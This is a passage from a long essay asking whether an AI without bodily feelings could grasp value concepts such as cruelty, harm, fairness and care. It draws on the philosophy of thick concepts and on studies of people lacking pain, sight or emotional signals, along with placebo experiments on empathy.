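4. To understand what insiders have against cruelty, one must share the feelings behind it.
5. So a being without those feelings cannot extend the concept to new cases.

The first three steps follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*. McDowell suggests that shapelessness explains the second. Cruel acts may have nothing in common that anyone could state in non-evaluative terms, in any language, so the outsider would have no such common feature to find. This is compatible with the widely accepted principle that two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some neutral respect, because each cruel act can be cruel because of its neutral features even if those features vary from act to act.

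Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, shows that the outsider's failure proves less than many philosophers have thought. Slipping quietly out of a conversation can be tactful, and so can interrupting one to save someone from a blunder. She compares four ways of breaking "tactful" down into a neutral part and a judgment that something is good:

| What makes an act tactful | Could an outsider predict the word's use? |
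|---|---|
| It has a neutral feature T, and T always makes an act good | Yes, by looking for T |
| It has T and is good because of T, but no rule states when T makes an act good | No |
| It is good because of features of a general kind, such as ones that show concern for feelings. The word's meaning does not list them, but they make any act good | In principle, though it would be very hard |
| It is good because of features of that general kind, and these have no neutral pattern in common | No |

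Only the first analysis conflicts with the outsider's failure. The third is the important one for machines because, if a neutral pattern exists but is too complicated for a person to notice, software that finds complicated patterns might find it. Shapelessness would rule this out, but Roberts acknowledges that there is no decisive argument for or against shapelessness.

Väyrynen doubts that shapelessness, even if true, would show anything special about values. Nobody has defined "horse" or "red" in other terms either, and the same may be true of "painful", which he does not regard as an evaluative word. Biologists also classify some structures of organisms in ways that do not seem to match the genes and cells that produce them. People learn "horse" from examples, without a definition, so the lack of a neutral definition for "cruel" does not show that learning the word takes a special faculty.

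Koons (2001) disputes the fourth step in *Emotions and Incommensurable Moral Concepts*. He argues that shapelessness shows that one needs the concept of cruelty to recognise new cases of it, but not that one needs any particular emotion to acquire the concept. He draws a comparison with the concept of belief. Very different machines might have nothing in common except that they have beliefs, yet nobody supposes that recognising a belief takes a special feeling. He also mentions Robert Harris, a murderer who knew that what he did was wrong and did not care, and a psychopath who understood a prison psychologist well enough to manipulate him.

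These cases are less decisive than the comparison with belief. Everyone knows murder is wrong, so Harris's case does not show that he could have extended the concept of wrongness to something as unusual as the mat. The psychopath's insight seems to have covered only what was useful to him. Both men had also grown up with human bodies and at least some human emotions.

### An outsider raised on insiders' talk

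A language model has more to learn from than the outsider McDowell describes. His outsider has only neutral descriptions of what people do, while a model's training text contains insiders' verdicts, along with their reasons, excuses, quarrels and apologies. For example, some people explain why forgetting an invitation was cruel, and others reply that it was an honest mistake. Even if cruel acts share no neutral pattern, they might share an evaluative one, and a learner that has read the evaluations has some chance of finding it.

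McDowell's wording allows for such a learner. In the passage that Koons quotes, he says of predicting a community's judgments without sharing its admiration that "there need be no difficulty about that". He thinks nobody could do so without at least trying to make sense of the admiration. Bernard Williams, who introduced the phrase "thick concept", held a similar view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, he thought that an anthropologist who wants to follow a community's use of "chaste" must at least grasp the point of the word in imagination, though she can keep her own views about sex.

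Koons borrows a clearer case from the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan. A tribe believes itself superior to everyone else and calls certain people "plonk", meaning that their interests count for no more than an animal's. A visitor who finds the belief absurd can still learn to use the word as the tribe does, provided she understands the role that the tribe's pride plays. She needs a good model of the pride but doesn't have to feel it. Experiments, rather than McDowell's argument, would have to show whether a language model has good models of human feelings or only an approximation that works for common cases.

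Training a model on insiders' talk also has problems. Insiders disagree, and a word such as "chaste" means different things in a sermon and in a comedy, so the model has to infer whose standards apply. Insiders can also be wrong together, as doctors once were about newborn babies' pain. A model trained only on those doctors' writings would have predicted their mistaken judgments very well. McDowell's argument is about predicting what a community would say, which doesn't establish whether the mat actually harms the resident, as a care home needs to know.

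Shapelessness would also make the model's mistakes harder to find. If no neutral description covers exactly the cruel acts, no checklist of neutral features can confirm that the model extends the concept as people do. The only test is to give the model new cases and compare its answers with those of people who have thought carefully about the same cases for themselves.

A learner that cannot follow a concept may still behave well by deferring to those who can. Koons imagines Martians who run away screaming and kill themselves whenever humans do certain things, which have no pattern that humans can discern. He argues that humans should listen when a Martian warns them that they are about to do one of these things. A robot could likewise stop and ask before laying down anything new, but this works only if someone who understands the resident is awake to answer.

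### Pain, harm, fairness and care taken one at a time

The case that a concept depends on sensation is strongest for pain, since Chalmers's pure thinker could grasp that concept only in part. But people apply the concept well beyond their own experience. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone knows that it hurts more than a sprained ankle because patients have told her. She can draw on other pains to imagine it, while a language model has none. This difference would matter most for a combination nobody has described, such as an itch that starts each time a confused resident puts her feet down on a mat in the dark. A nurse can recall an itch and try to imagine this, but she may underestimate how frightening it is because she knows the mat is there and the resident may not.

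**Harm** is a wider concept than pain, and much of it involves no sensation. The philosopher Thomas Nagel's essay *Death* (1970) considers a man whose friends betray him behind his back and who never finds out. Nagel thinks the betrayal is bad for him, and that people are unhappy to discover betrayals because it is bad to be betrayed. Philosophers who hold that only experiences can be good or bad for someone disagree. The man feels nothing from the betrayal, so neither side can settle the matter by pointing to a sensation. Understanding why anyone would count it as a harm requires knowing about friendship, trust and reputation, which people learn about by living among others and by talking and reading.

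Bakshi argues that the legal concepts of harm, trespass, assault and battery presuppose someone with a body that others can hurt, move or confine. He infers that much of the law could not meaningfully apply to an agent without one. This argument concerns who can be a party to a case and does not show that a judge must have a body. Assault and battery also do not always involve pain. In the common law, a person can commit assault without touching anyone, by making someone expect immediate violence, and an unwanted touch can be battery even if it does not hurt. Bakshi himself concludes that the evidence does not establish the strong claim that general intelligence requires a body.

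The mat shows how attention to sensation can mislead. The itch is mild, and she can escape it by lifting her feet. The more serious harm may be that she can no longer get out of bed, walk to the window or reach the toilet. Someone who judged the mat by remembering what itching is like might well decide that it is harmless, while someone who had read about the restraint of patients might not. Yet how much confinement matters to her also depends on how it feels to want to get up and be afraid to, so emotion is still relevant to judging the harm.

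**Fairness** depends least on the senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an analysis of "distributively just" by the philosophers Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka. On their analysis, a just distribution is good because of certain properties it has as a distribution, but the meaning of the phrase does not specify which properties. To apply it, people have to decide how much equality, need, effort and earlier promises should count, and they do this largely by arguing. Children may first notice questions of fairness through emotion, since a child resents getting the smaller slice long before she can defend a principle. But resentment is much better at alerting people that their own share is too small than that it is too big.

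Fairness still depends indirectly on sensation when things have to be shared according to need. If a cold ward has one spare heater and two residents, a fair decision requires knowing which of them suffers more from the cold. A model that reasoned very well about equality could decide unfairly because it misjudged their suffering.

**Care** is different because the word names a motive as well as a kind of treatment. Nel Noddings, a founder of the ethics of care, describes a mother who hears her baby crying and feels "I must" do something, without first reasoning that she ought to. Two night workers might check the resident's feet equally often, one because she is worried and the other because an inspector is coming. They are likely to behave differently once the inspector has gone, or when something happens that the checklist does not cover. A model could learn this difference in motive from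 novels, memoirs and relatives' complaints, which often describe it. Recognising care in this way requires much knowledge of emotion and social life, but perhaps not the ability to feel emotion.

Giving care in the full sense seems to require being moved. Koons, who denies that anyone needs emotions to apply moral concepts, agrees with McDowell that a being without emotional responses would not be a moral agent. The arguments from Damasio and Haugeland are most persuasive here, because both concern what makes anything matter to the one who judges. They don't settle whether a machine without feelings could reliably do what a caring person would. If it could, the resident might be as safe with it as with the worried night worker, although it would not be caring for her in Noddings's sense.

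## People who lack a sensation, an emotion or part of the body's signals

People who lack something a body normally supplies, whether they grew up without it or lost it through illness or injury, can help show whether value concepts such as cruelty and care depend on it. If a concept does, these people should make mistakes with it that others can notice. A more direct test, raising a child without a body, is impossible.

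### Growing up without pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain have felt little or no physical pain since birth. The condition is extremely rare. Schon, Parker and Woods write in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* (2018) that not even heat or inflammation hurts. In *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (2006), Cox, Reimann and colleagues traced one form to faults in a single gene. They examined six children, aged 4 to 14, from three families in northern Pakistan. The children could feel a hard squeeze of the Achilles tendon or a needle entering a vein, but neither bothered them. All six had bitten and injured their lips or tongues when they were small. Most had also had a broken bone or a bone infection, which people noticed only because the child was limping or had stopped using a limb.

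None of the six knew what pain felt like, but the older ones knew what should cause it and would act as if they were hurt after a football tackle. Doing this convincingly takes some judgment about which tackles would hurt. The research had begun with another boy, who probably had the same genetic fault and who performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He presumably knew what the crowd expected knives and coals to do to a person, but whatever he knew did not lead him to protect himself. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof.

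The six children could feel touch, temperature and tickling normally. Cox and colleagues did not test itching, so even these children might have felt the mat.

In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested how a small group of patients with the condition and a comparison group judged other people's pain. The two groups did not differ in how painful they rated situations described in words, and they were very similar in how readily they saw pain in people's faces. But when they watched video clips of injuries in which they could neither see nor hear the victim react, the patients rated the injuries as less painful than the comparison group did, disagreed more among themselves and found the clips less upsetting.

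The patients' ratings of pain in both faces and injuries depended strongly on emotional empathy, the tendency to be moved by what others feel. Patients with more emotional empathy gave higher ratings. The comparison group showed no such connection.

Rating described situations mostly tests whether people know how bad familiar injuries are, and the patients passed that test. Rating silent clips comes closer to testing whether they can extend that knowledge to new cases. A phrase such as "trapped her finger in a car door" names a familiar kind of event, and anyone can learn how bad that kind is by listening to other people. In a film, the viewer sees only a door moving at a certain speed towards a finger and has to work out the rest. People who feel pain can do this by drawing on years of their own bumps and cuts. The patients had no such experience, but some of them apparently made up for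 it with concern for the victim.

Nobody measured what the people in the clips felt, so the patients' ratings can only be called lower than the comparison group's. The patients also disagreed more among themselves, which suggests that some of them were judging badly. The comparison group may have overrated the injuries, perhaps because people who feel pain wince at them, but that would not explain the patients' disagreement. The patients rated described situations normally, so a habit of avoiding the top of the scale would not explain their lower ratings of the clips.

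The resident with the mat resembles the people in the silent clips, since she cannot say what she feels and it may be too dark to see her face. A language model reading a written report about her has an easier task, like that of the patients who heard descriptions. However, if the night worker who writes the report has not noticed that she is frightened, the worker will not mention it.

In 2009, Danziger and two colleagues studied what happens in the brain during such judgments by scanning 13 patients and 13 other people while both groups watched injuries and pained faces, as Jarrett (2009) describes in *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain*. According to a popular theory, people understand someone else's pain by simulating it with their own pain system. If so, the patients' brains should have responded weakly. Yet the anterior insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, two regions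 that supporters of the theory had emphasised, became active in both groups. In Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, Danziger says that the team had expected "a huge difference".

Stronger activity in those two regions went with stronger physical arousal only in the comparison group. The patients' empathy scores, unlike the comparison group's, rose with activity in midline brain regions that people use to take someone else's perspective. Danziger told Science News that the patients' way of empathising is "far from automatic". People born without a limb may do something similar. According to *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* (2024), brain regions linked to emotional empathy respond when these people see an injury to the body part they have never had, and these people seem to understand the pain by inference.

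People with ordinary bodies may also depend on inference more than they realise. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (2016) reports that in healthy adults, seeing someone else's pain produces a different pattern of brain activity from feeling one's own. It concludes that people understand another person's pain mainly by inferring that person's state of mind, which might explain why they tend to underrate the suffering. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *COMMENT peut –on comprendre une douleur que l’on a jamais éprouvée ?* describes research in which health workers underestimated patients' pain in every setting, and by more when the pain was more intense. The newspaper also reports Danziger's view that everyone is more or less insensitive to other people's pain, especially when there is no visible wound or pained expression. So although having felt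 pain helps people judge the silent clips, a nurse who has felt a lot of pain can still misjudge the resident's.

These patients are a poor model of a mind that feels nothing, because they have other bad feelings. The insula and the mid-cingulate cortex also respond to grief and to being left out, and Danziger suggests that patients may understand physical pain by relating it to their own emotional pain. The patients also grew up around people who cry when they get hurt. One patient reported a single intense headache, although it is hard to know what someone with no other experience of pain means by "headache". These cases show that a person can learn a great deal about pain without the sensation, but not whether anyone could do so without ever having felt bad in any way, as a language model would have to if it has no feelings.

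### What people born blind know about colour

Blindness from birth is far more common than insensitivity to pain, and philosophers have long asked how much a person can understand about colour without seeing it. John Locke thought that someone born blind could learn that marigolds are yellow and still suppose that "yellow" meant a texture. The neuroscientist Marina Bedny and her colleagues tested such understanding in a 2019 study, described in the online magazine Inverse. They asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to order animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups agreed fairly well about everything except colour.

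From this result, Bedny's group concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from other things they know about it. Someone who knows that bats are mammals can infer that they have fur, and can infer something about their shape from the fact that they fly, but has no similar way to infer that flamingos are pink. If blind people instead learned what animals look like by remembering what sighted people tell them, we would expect them to know colours well, because colour is the easiest of these features to put into words.

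In a 2021 study of how people reason about colour, blind participants often disagreed about the usual colour of ordinary things such as strawberries and stop signs. But when the researchers invented new kinds of object, blind and sighted participants made the same predictions about their colours. Both groups considered whether the object was natural or made by people, and whether its colour mattered to its purpose. The US National Eye Institute (2021) reports that blind people understand why two bananas are likely to be the same colour. The science writer Barratt says this understanding almost certainly comes from language.

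So the blind participants were better at extending the concept of colour to new objects than at recalling its standard examples, which is surprising given that they had learned about colour only by hearing about it. Talk had apparently given them a theory of why things have the colours they do, which they could apply to things nobody had mentioned to them. People also talk about why things cause harm, such as how fear affects sleep or how weeks in bed affect muscles. A learner might build a similar theory of harm from such talk and apply it to a mat that no one has described.

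Their knowledge had gaps, however. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* (2025) notes that in the animal study only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. It also describes an earlier experiment where most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables when asked, but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. Some associations are also weaker without sight. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age also judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

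Colour is in one respect an easier case than harm, because two people can agree about the colour of a strawberry without either caring what colour it is. A theory of colour therefore doesn't need to explain why anything is good or bad for anyone, and success in learning colour concepts is only indirect evidence that a learner could acquire a value concept in the same way.

### Pain that does not bother the person who has it

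People with pain asymbolia, which usually follows damage to one side of the brain, feel pain but hardly mind it. They can tell that a pinprick is painful but barely react to it. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases since 1928. These patients have the sensation that the children in Pakistan lacked, but it no longer seems bad to them. This makes it doubtful that understanding harm depends on a single ingredient called "the feeling of pain".

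Neurologists have often suspected that asymbolia results from damage to the insula, the region that became active in both groups in Danziger's scans. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues tested this idea in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (2015) with a man they call Roger. When he was 28, a brain infection destroyed most of his insula on both sides, along with nearly all of the anterior cingulate cortex and all of the amygdala, two other regions that researchers associate with the unpleasantness of pain. Asked to keep his hand in water at 0 °C for as long as he could, he lasted 87 seconds on average, while 29 healthy men lasted 185. In three of his four attempts he rated the pain as the worst the scale allowed.

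Roger suffers without these regions, so suffering cannot consist of activity in them. The patients Danziger scanned may therefore have felt nothing like pain, even if their brains responded like other people's.

The insula may matter more for recognising other people's pain. In *Anterior insular cortex is necessary for empathetic pain perception* (2012), Gu and colleagues tested a few patients with damage to the front of the insula. These patients were slower and less accurate than others at judging whether people in pictures were in pain. Patients with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex had no such difficulty. If this result and Roger's both hold up, the abilities to suffer and to notice suffering depend partly on different brain tissue, and a being could suffer without being very good at noticing when others do.

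### Judging harm with weakened emotions

Some brain injuries weaken the emotions people feel about one another without affecting pain. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six people whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain, was damaged in adulthood. Damasio, whose theory of somatic markers relies on such patients, was one of the researchers. The six had broadly normal intelligence, but interviews and family reports showed that they had little empathy, guilt or embarrassment. Their skin also barely responded to disturbing pictures.

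The patients read 50 short scenarios and said whether they would do what each one proposed. Twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve with no damage answered the same questions. The patients judged most of the scenarios normally. Like everyone else, they said they would not abandon a baby just to escape the burden of caring for it. They differed on 13 scenarios in which someone has to hurt a person directly for a greater good, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people. The odds that a patient would say yes to one of these were about five times the odds for the comparison groups, and the difference went in the same direction in all 13.

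Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules, such as not harming people and saving as many as possible. Following these rules gives the usual answer unless they conflict, in which case most people recoil from smothering the baby and the patients do not. Other findings fit this explanation. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* (2012), healthy people who sweat more in response to these dilemmas are less willing to approve the harm, while ventromedial patients approve it without this reaction. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region essential for memory, were instead more aroused than other people and less willing to sacrifice anyone.

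Emotion therefore seems to influence such judgments, at least in six patients and on one kind of dilemma. Whether the patients were wrong is much less clear, because a utilitarian philosopher with a healthy brain would give many of the same answers and could defend them. The patients' answers show that they weigh harms differently, not that they have lost the concept of harm.

Ventromedial patients' judgments about intentions look more like mistakes. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2018) reports that these patients tend to judge an act by its outcome and neglect what the person meant to do. If someone put what he believed was poison in a colleague's coffee, but it turned out to be sugar, most people would condemn him severely. A judge who looked only at the outcome would see little wrong, and almost nobody would defend that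 as a reasonable alternative view.

These patients still have some emotions. When someone offers them an unfair share of real money, they reject it more often than other people do, even though this leaves them with nothing. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to anger that the patients cannot control. The same patients who feel too little when a stranger in a story might die therefore feel too much when they are treated unfairly themselves. If this is right, a person can react strongly to their own losses without much concern for other people's.

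### Damage before the concepts have formed

All six of Koenigs's patients had grown up with normal emotions and learned right from wrong before their injuries. In *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (1999), Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered similar damage before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic mental abilities and grew up in stable homes with educated parents, but they lied, stole and showed no remorse. Unlike people injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about moral problems, as if they had never properly learned the rules.

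In a larger comparison, *Arrested development* (2014), Taber-Thomas and colleagues asked people with brain damage about simple situations in which they could gain by breaking a moral rule or hurting someone. Those whose damage dated from childhood or adolescence were more likely than others to approve of doing so, while those damaged as adults rejected such acts as firmly as anyone else. *The neurobiology of moral sense* (2013), a review, adds that early damage can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it.

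This is some of the best evidence that feelings help people acquire moral concepts, and that people can keep much of what they have learned after the feelings weaken. It also challenges the view that language alone is enough to acquire these concepts. The two people in the 1999 study did not learn what most children learn about right and wrong, although they heard as much about it as other children, and probably more because they were so often in trouble.

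But a child has to take an interest in a lesson to learn from it, and these children may not have cared whether their parents approved. Training, by contrast, adjusts a language model after every wrong prediction, whether or not anything matters to it. Besides producing feelings, the damaged tissue helps people foresee the consequences of their actions, and a child who could not foresee them would learn badly from punishment even if she felt sorry.

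### Whether psychopaths know right from wrong

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include shallow emotions, callousness and a lack of remorse. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, tested 14 psychopaths and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic hospital, along with 35 men from outside the hospital. One test raised levels of the stress hormone cortisol in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths. Yet the three groups' answers did not differ significantly on 21 of the dilemmas that researchers had used with ventromedial patients. All three groups were more willing to harm someone from a distance, for example by diverting a runaway trolley with a switch, than with their own hands. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but are not moved by them.

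Fourteen people are too few to establish that there was no difference. On 4 of the 11 dilemmas in which the harm would benefit others, the psychopaths said yes 20 to 40 percentage points more often, which could be chance or a real difference. The wording of the question is also a problem, because the men had to say whether they would do the act, not whether it was wrong. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) separates these two questions. As its title indicates, psychopathic traits affected what people chose but not what they judged.

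Larger studies mostly support a weaker version of the conclusion. *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* describes a test in which 109 prisoners had to distinguish acts that are morally wrong, such as hitting a waiter, from acts that merely break a convention, such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but some components of the scores did. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) that found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgments.

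But these tests may be too easy. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which someone can apply without any feeling for the victim. When its researchers asked members of the public about causing other people distress, those with more psychopathic traits judged differently. If the main harm of the mat is that it frightens the resident, a psychopathic nurse might pass every test of moral knowledge and still see little wrong with it. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) also describes evidence that people with these traits differ both in what they find acceptable and in what they think society finds acceptable, and the second would be a difference in knowledge.

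Psychopathy is therefore good evidence that someone can know many moral rules without being moved by them. It is weaker evidence that someone can apply those rules correctly in every case, because psychopaths differ from other people in the subtle cases. Like Danziger's patients, psychopaths still have feelings. They get bored, angry and hurt, and they have spent their lives learning how others react.

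### Losing the body's signals as an adult

A spinal cord injury can cut off sensation from much of the body. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (2025) compares people who have functionally complete spinal cord injuries at chest level with uninjured people. Those with injuries described themselves as less inclined to take other people's point of view and less concerned about them. This may be due to pain rather than the lost signals, because many people with such injuries have constant pain, and the study links chronic pain itself to being less inclined to help. Christov-Moore and colleagues theorize that vulnerability is a source of care, but for these people, additional suffering may have left less attention for anyone else.

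Locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a stroke in the brainstem, leaves a person awake and aware but almost completely paralysed, often able to move only the eyes. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby wrote *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997) in this condition, blinking his left eye to choose each letter as an assistant recited the alphabet. In one passage, he grieves that he can no longer ruffle his son's hair. He could hardly act on his surroundings, but he still had the concept of care and was still moved by it.

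Bauby could still feel much of his body, as most people with locked-in syndrome can. Even someone with a spinal injury high in the neck still gets signals from the heart and gut through the vagus nerve, which bypasses the spinal cord, and hormones still reach the brain through the blood. No known patient has lost every signal from inside the body and gone on thinking, so human cases cannot show what would happen to a mind that had lost them all.

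An emulated human brain might also lack a body's signals. If engineers copied an adult, they would copy values that had formed in a body, so the emulation would resemble someone injured late in life more than someone who had never had the signals. People whose brains are damaged in adulthood, unlike those injured early, keep most of what they know about right and wrong, which suggests that the emulation might too. Damasio's "as-if" loop is also encouraging, because the copy would include the brain's maps of the body, which might supply some feeling without a body. Emulating a newborn would be far riskier, because it would not yet have had the experiences that seem to teach children moral concepts.

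In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, a 2008 study of what emulating a brain would require, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom expect an emulation to need a simulated body. This body would pass signals between the brain and its surroundings and maintain any bodily states that affect the brain. They distinguish an adequate simulation, which gives the emulation enough of the right information to function and act, from a convincing one, which feels much like the original body.

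An adequate body in this sense might let the emulation walk and talk but reproduce its heartbeat, gut and hormones only crudely. Evidence from patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage suggests that its makers could overlook the consequences, because an emulation whose emotional signals were too weak might still recite moral rules perfectly and give normal answers in all the easy cases. Before the scan, the makers would have to question the original person about cases in which rules conflict, or in which someone tries to do harm and fails. They would then have to check whether the emulation still gave the same answers after running for years.

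## Experiments that change what people feel

People born without pain and people with brain injuries differ from others in more than one way, so it is hard to tell which difference affects their judgment. An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomly assigning healthy adults to groups and changing what one group feels for an hour or two. If people draw on their own bodily feelings when they judge that something hurts, is wrong or is unfair, dulling or adding a feeling should change the judgment.

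If changing a feeling changes a judgment, the judgment still might not require the feeling. A loud radio can disrupt someone's mental arithmetic, even though deaf people can do arithmetic. If the judgment stays the same, the feeling may be irrelevant, but the experimenter may also have changed it too little, or people may have known where it came from and ignored it.

### A painkiller with nothing in it

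A pill with no active ingredient can reduce pain if the person who takes it expects it to. *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation* (Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues, 2015) used such a placebo to test whether people who feel less pain themselves also see less of it in others. A doctor told half the volunteers they were getting an expensive and highly effective painkiller. The experimenters then secretly weakened the electric shocks they gave these volunteers, so that the pill seemed to work. The other half took no pill.

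Each volunteer then lay in a brain scanner and received short shocks to the back of the hand, some painful and some not. On other trials, a coloured arrow and a photograph of a face indicated that a woman beside the scanner was getting a shock. She was working with the researchers and never got one. The volunteers knew she had taken no painkiller.

Researchers often express the difference between two groups as Cohen's d:

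d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

Among the 102 volunteers in the analysis, the placebo group rated their own pain lower than the other group did (d = 0.79). They also rated the woman's pain lower (d = 0.52) and found watching her less unpleasant (d = 0.44). Here, d is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.52 means that the average person in the placebo group rated the woman's pain lower than about 70% of the other group did. The anterior insula and the mid-cingulate cortex were also less active in the placebo group, both when the volunteers got shocks and when the woman seemed to get them.

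Placebo painkillers seem to work partly by making the brain release its own opioids. In a second experiment, 50 people went through the placebo procedure, and half of them also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioids. Those on naltrexone rated both their own pain (d = 0.62) and the other person's (d = 0.70) higher than those without it did. Their ratings were similar to those of people who took no pill in the first experiment. Rütgen and colleagues caution that naltrexone may have restored empathy only indirectly, by restoring the volunteers' own pain. Either way, how people felt seems to have affected how much pain they thought someone else was in.

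It also misled them, because nothing had changed for the woman. The volunteers apparently judged her pain by their own without allowing for the pill's effect. A nurse could make the same mistake by testing the itching mat with her own feet. If years of walking had hardened her soles, she might feel nothing and conclude that the resident felt nothing either.

One weakness of the first experiment is that the researchers excluded ten people from the placebo group because the placebo did not work on them. The people who remained may have been unusually suggestible, and suggestible people may also give the answers they think a researcher wants. This objection applies less to the naltrexone experiment, because everyone in it had received the placebo and neither they nor the experimenters knew who was on the drug.

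Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, acknowledge that the placebo studies all come from their own laboratory and have not yet been independently replicated. *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* describes a similar result from another group, which used a real painkiller, acetaminophen (paracetamol). Students took either 1,000 mg of the drug or a placebo, then listened to blasts of noise. Those on the drug found the noise less unpleasant, thought it would be less unpleasant for other students, and felt less concern for them.

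### Feeling less and noticing less

Braunstein and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a drug from the effect of believing in it. They gave 35 people naltrexone on one day and a dummy pill on another, and told them that both pills improved the scanner's images. People rated their own shocks as less painful on naltrexone (d = 0.43, where d is here the average change divided by the spread of individual changes), although the researchers had expected the drug to make the shocks more painful by blocking the brain's natural pain relief. They also found it less unpleasant to watch another person get shocks (d = 0.36). Their ratings of that person's pain fell by less (d = 0.21), which could be due to chance.

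Nobody knows why the drug had the opposite of the expected effect, though earlier studies of naltrexone also found conflicting effects on pain. Still, people's own pain and their discomfort at someone else's changed in the same direction. Braunstein and colleagues suggest that volunteers' beliefs about the pill may explain the larger effect on ratings of the other person's pain in the placebo studies. But their experiment was too small to detect an effect of 0.21 reliably, so it does not show that these ratings stayed the same.

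When the other person is enjoying something, acetaminophen seems to separate empathic feelings more clearly from judgments of what that person feels. Mischkowski, Crocker and Way (2019), in *A Social Analgesic?*, gave volunteers 1,000 mg of the drug or a placebo and tested how much they shared other people's pleasure. Ohio University's *OHIO study* (2019) reports that the drug reduced the volunteers' own pleasure and empathic feelings but did not change how much pleasure they thought the others felt.

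Pain is unpleasant, but it also has a location and a quality, such as stinging or aching. *Another's pain in my brain* (Hartmann, Rütgen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people use this sensory part to understand others' pain. The experimenters rubbed a gel on the right hands of 45 volunteers and told them it was a powerful anaesthetic. Shocks to that hand then hurt less than shocks to the left one. If the volunteers had understood another person's pain by re-creating the sensation in their own matching hand, they should have seen less pain when that person's right hand was shocked. They rated the other person's pain alike for both hands, and their brain activity did not differ either.

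The same 45 people also looked at photographs of hands in everyday accidents. Hartmann, Riva and colleagues again found no reduction in empathy specific to the right hand (*Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, 2021). In an exploratory analysis, the anterior insula was more active when the volunteers saw right hands in pain. However, *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* reports that a placebo reduced activity in the posterior insula, which it classifies as a sensory area, while people empathised with someone in pain.

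On balance, people seem to understand each other's pain more through how bad it feels than through where it is or what kind of sensation it is. If so, these results favour internal embodiment over external embodiment. Covering the care home's robot with pressure sensors would then give it the part of pain that people rely on less.

### Helping when it takes effort

*Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* (Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people in less pain also do less for others. The researchers gave 45 volunteers a placebo painkiller and compared them with 45 who had none. In each of 75 rounds, the volunteer could either rest and let another person supposedly receive six painful shocks, or squeeze a handle at 30% to 70% of full strength to spare that person one to five of them.

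The placebo group helped less often when a squeeze would prevent a single shock, but the two groups helped at almost the same rate when it would prevent five. The placebo group also squeezed slightly less hard after choosing to help, averaging 0.43 against 0.44 on the study's measure of force. The groups did not differ when they squeezed to earn money for themselves, so the placebo probably had not made people generally lazy or weak.

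Hartmann and colleagues suggest that sparing someone five shocks seems obviously right, whereas sparing them one leaves more room for choice. Much of the work in a care home similarly involves sparing people small discomforts. A night worker whose own feelings were dulled might still pull a resident out of a burning room but not bother to get up and move an itchy mat.

However, the experiment did not reproduce the earlier finding about empathy. The placebo reduced the volunteers' own pain, but the two groups did not differ reliably in how much pain they thought the other person was in or how unpleasant they found it. The differences were between 0.04 and 0.15, much smaller than in the 2015 experiments. It is unclear why the placebo reduced helping if it did not reduce empathy.

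Hartmann and colleagues compared individual participants and found that those who reported less pain from their own shocks also found the other person's shocks less unpleasant, and that those who found them less unpleasant helped less. They had not planned this analysis, and the first link has a simple alternative explanation. They calculated pain relief from the placebo by subtracting each person's pain rating from 7, so someone who gave low ratings to everything would appear to have strong pain relief and little empathy.

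In the same data, volunteers who found it more unpleasant when the other person was shocked tended to help more often, though the relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match). Their estimates of how painful the shocks were did not predict how often they helped (0.01).

### Bitter drinks and moral judgment

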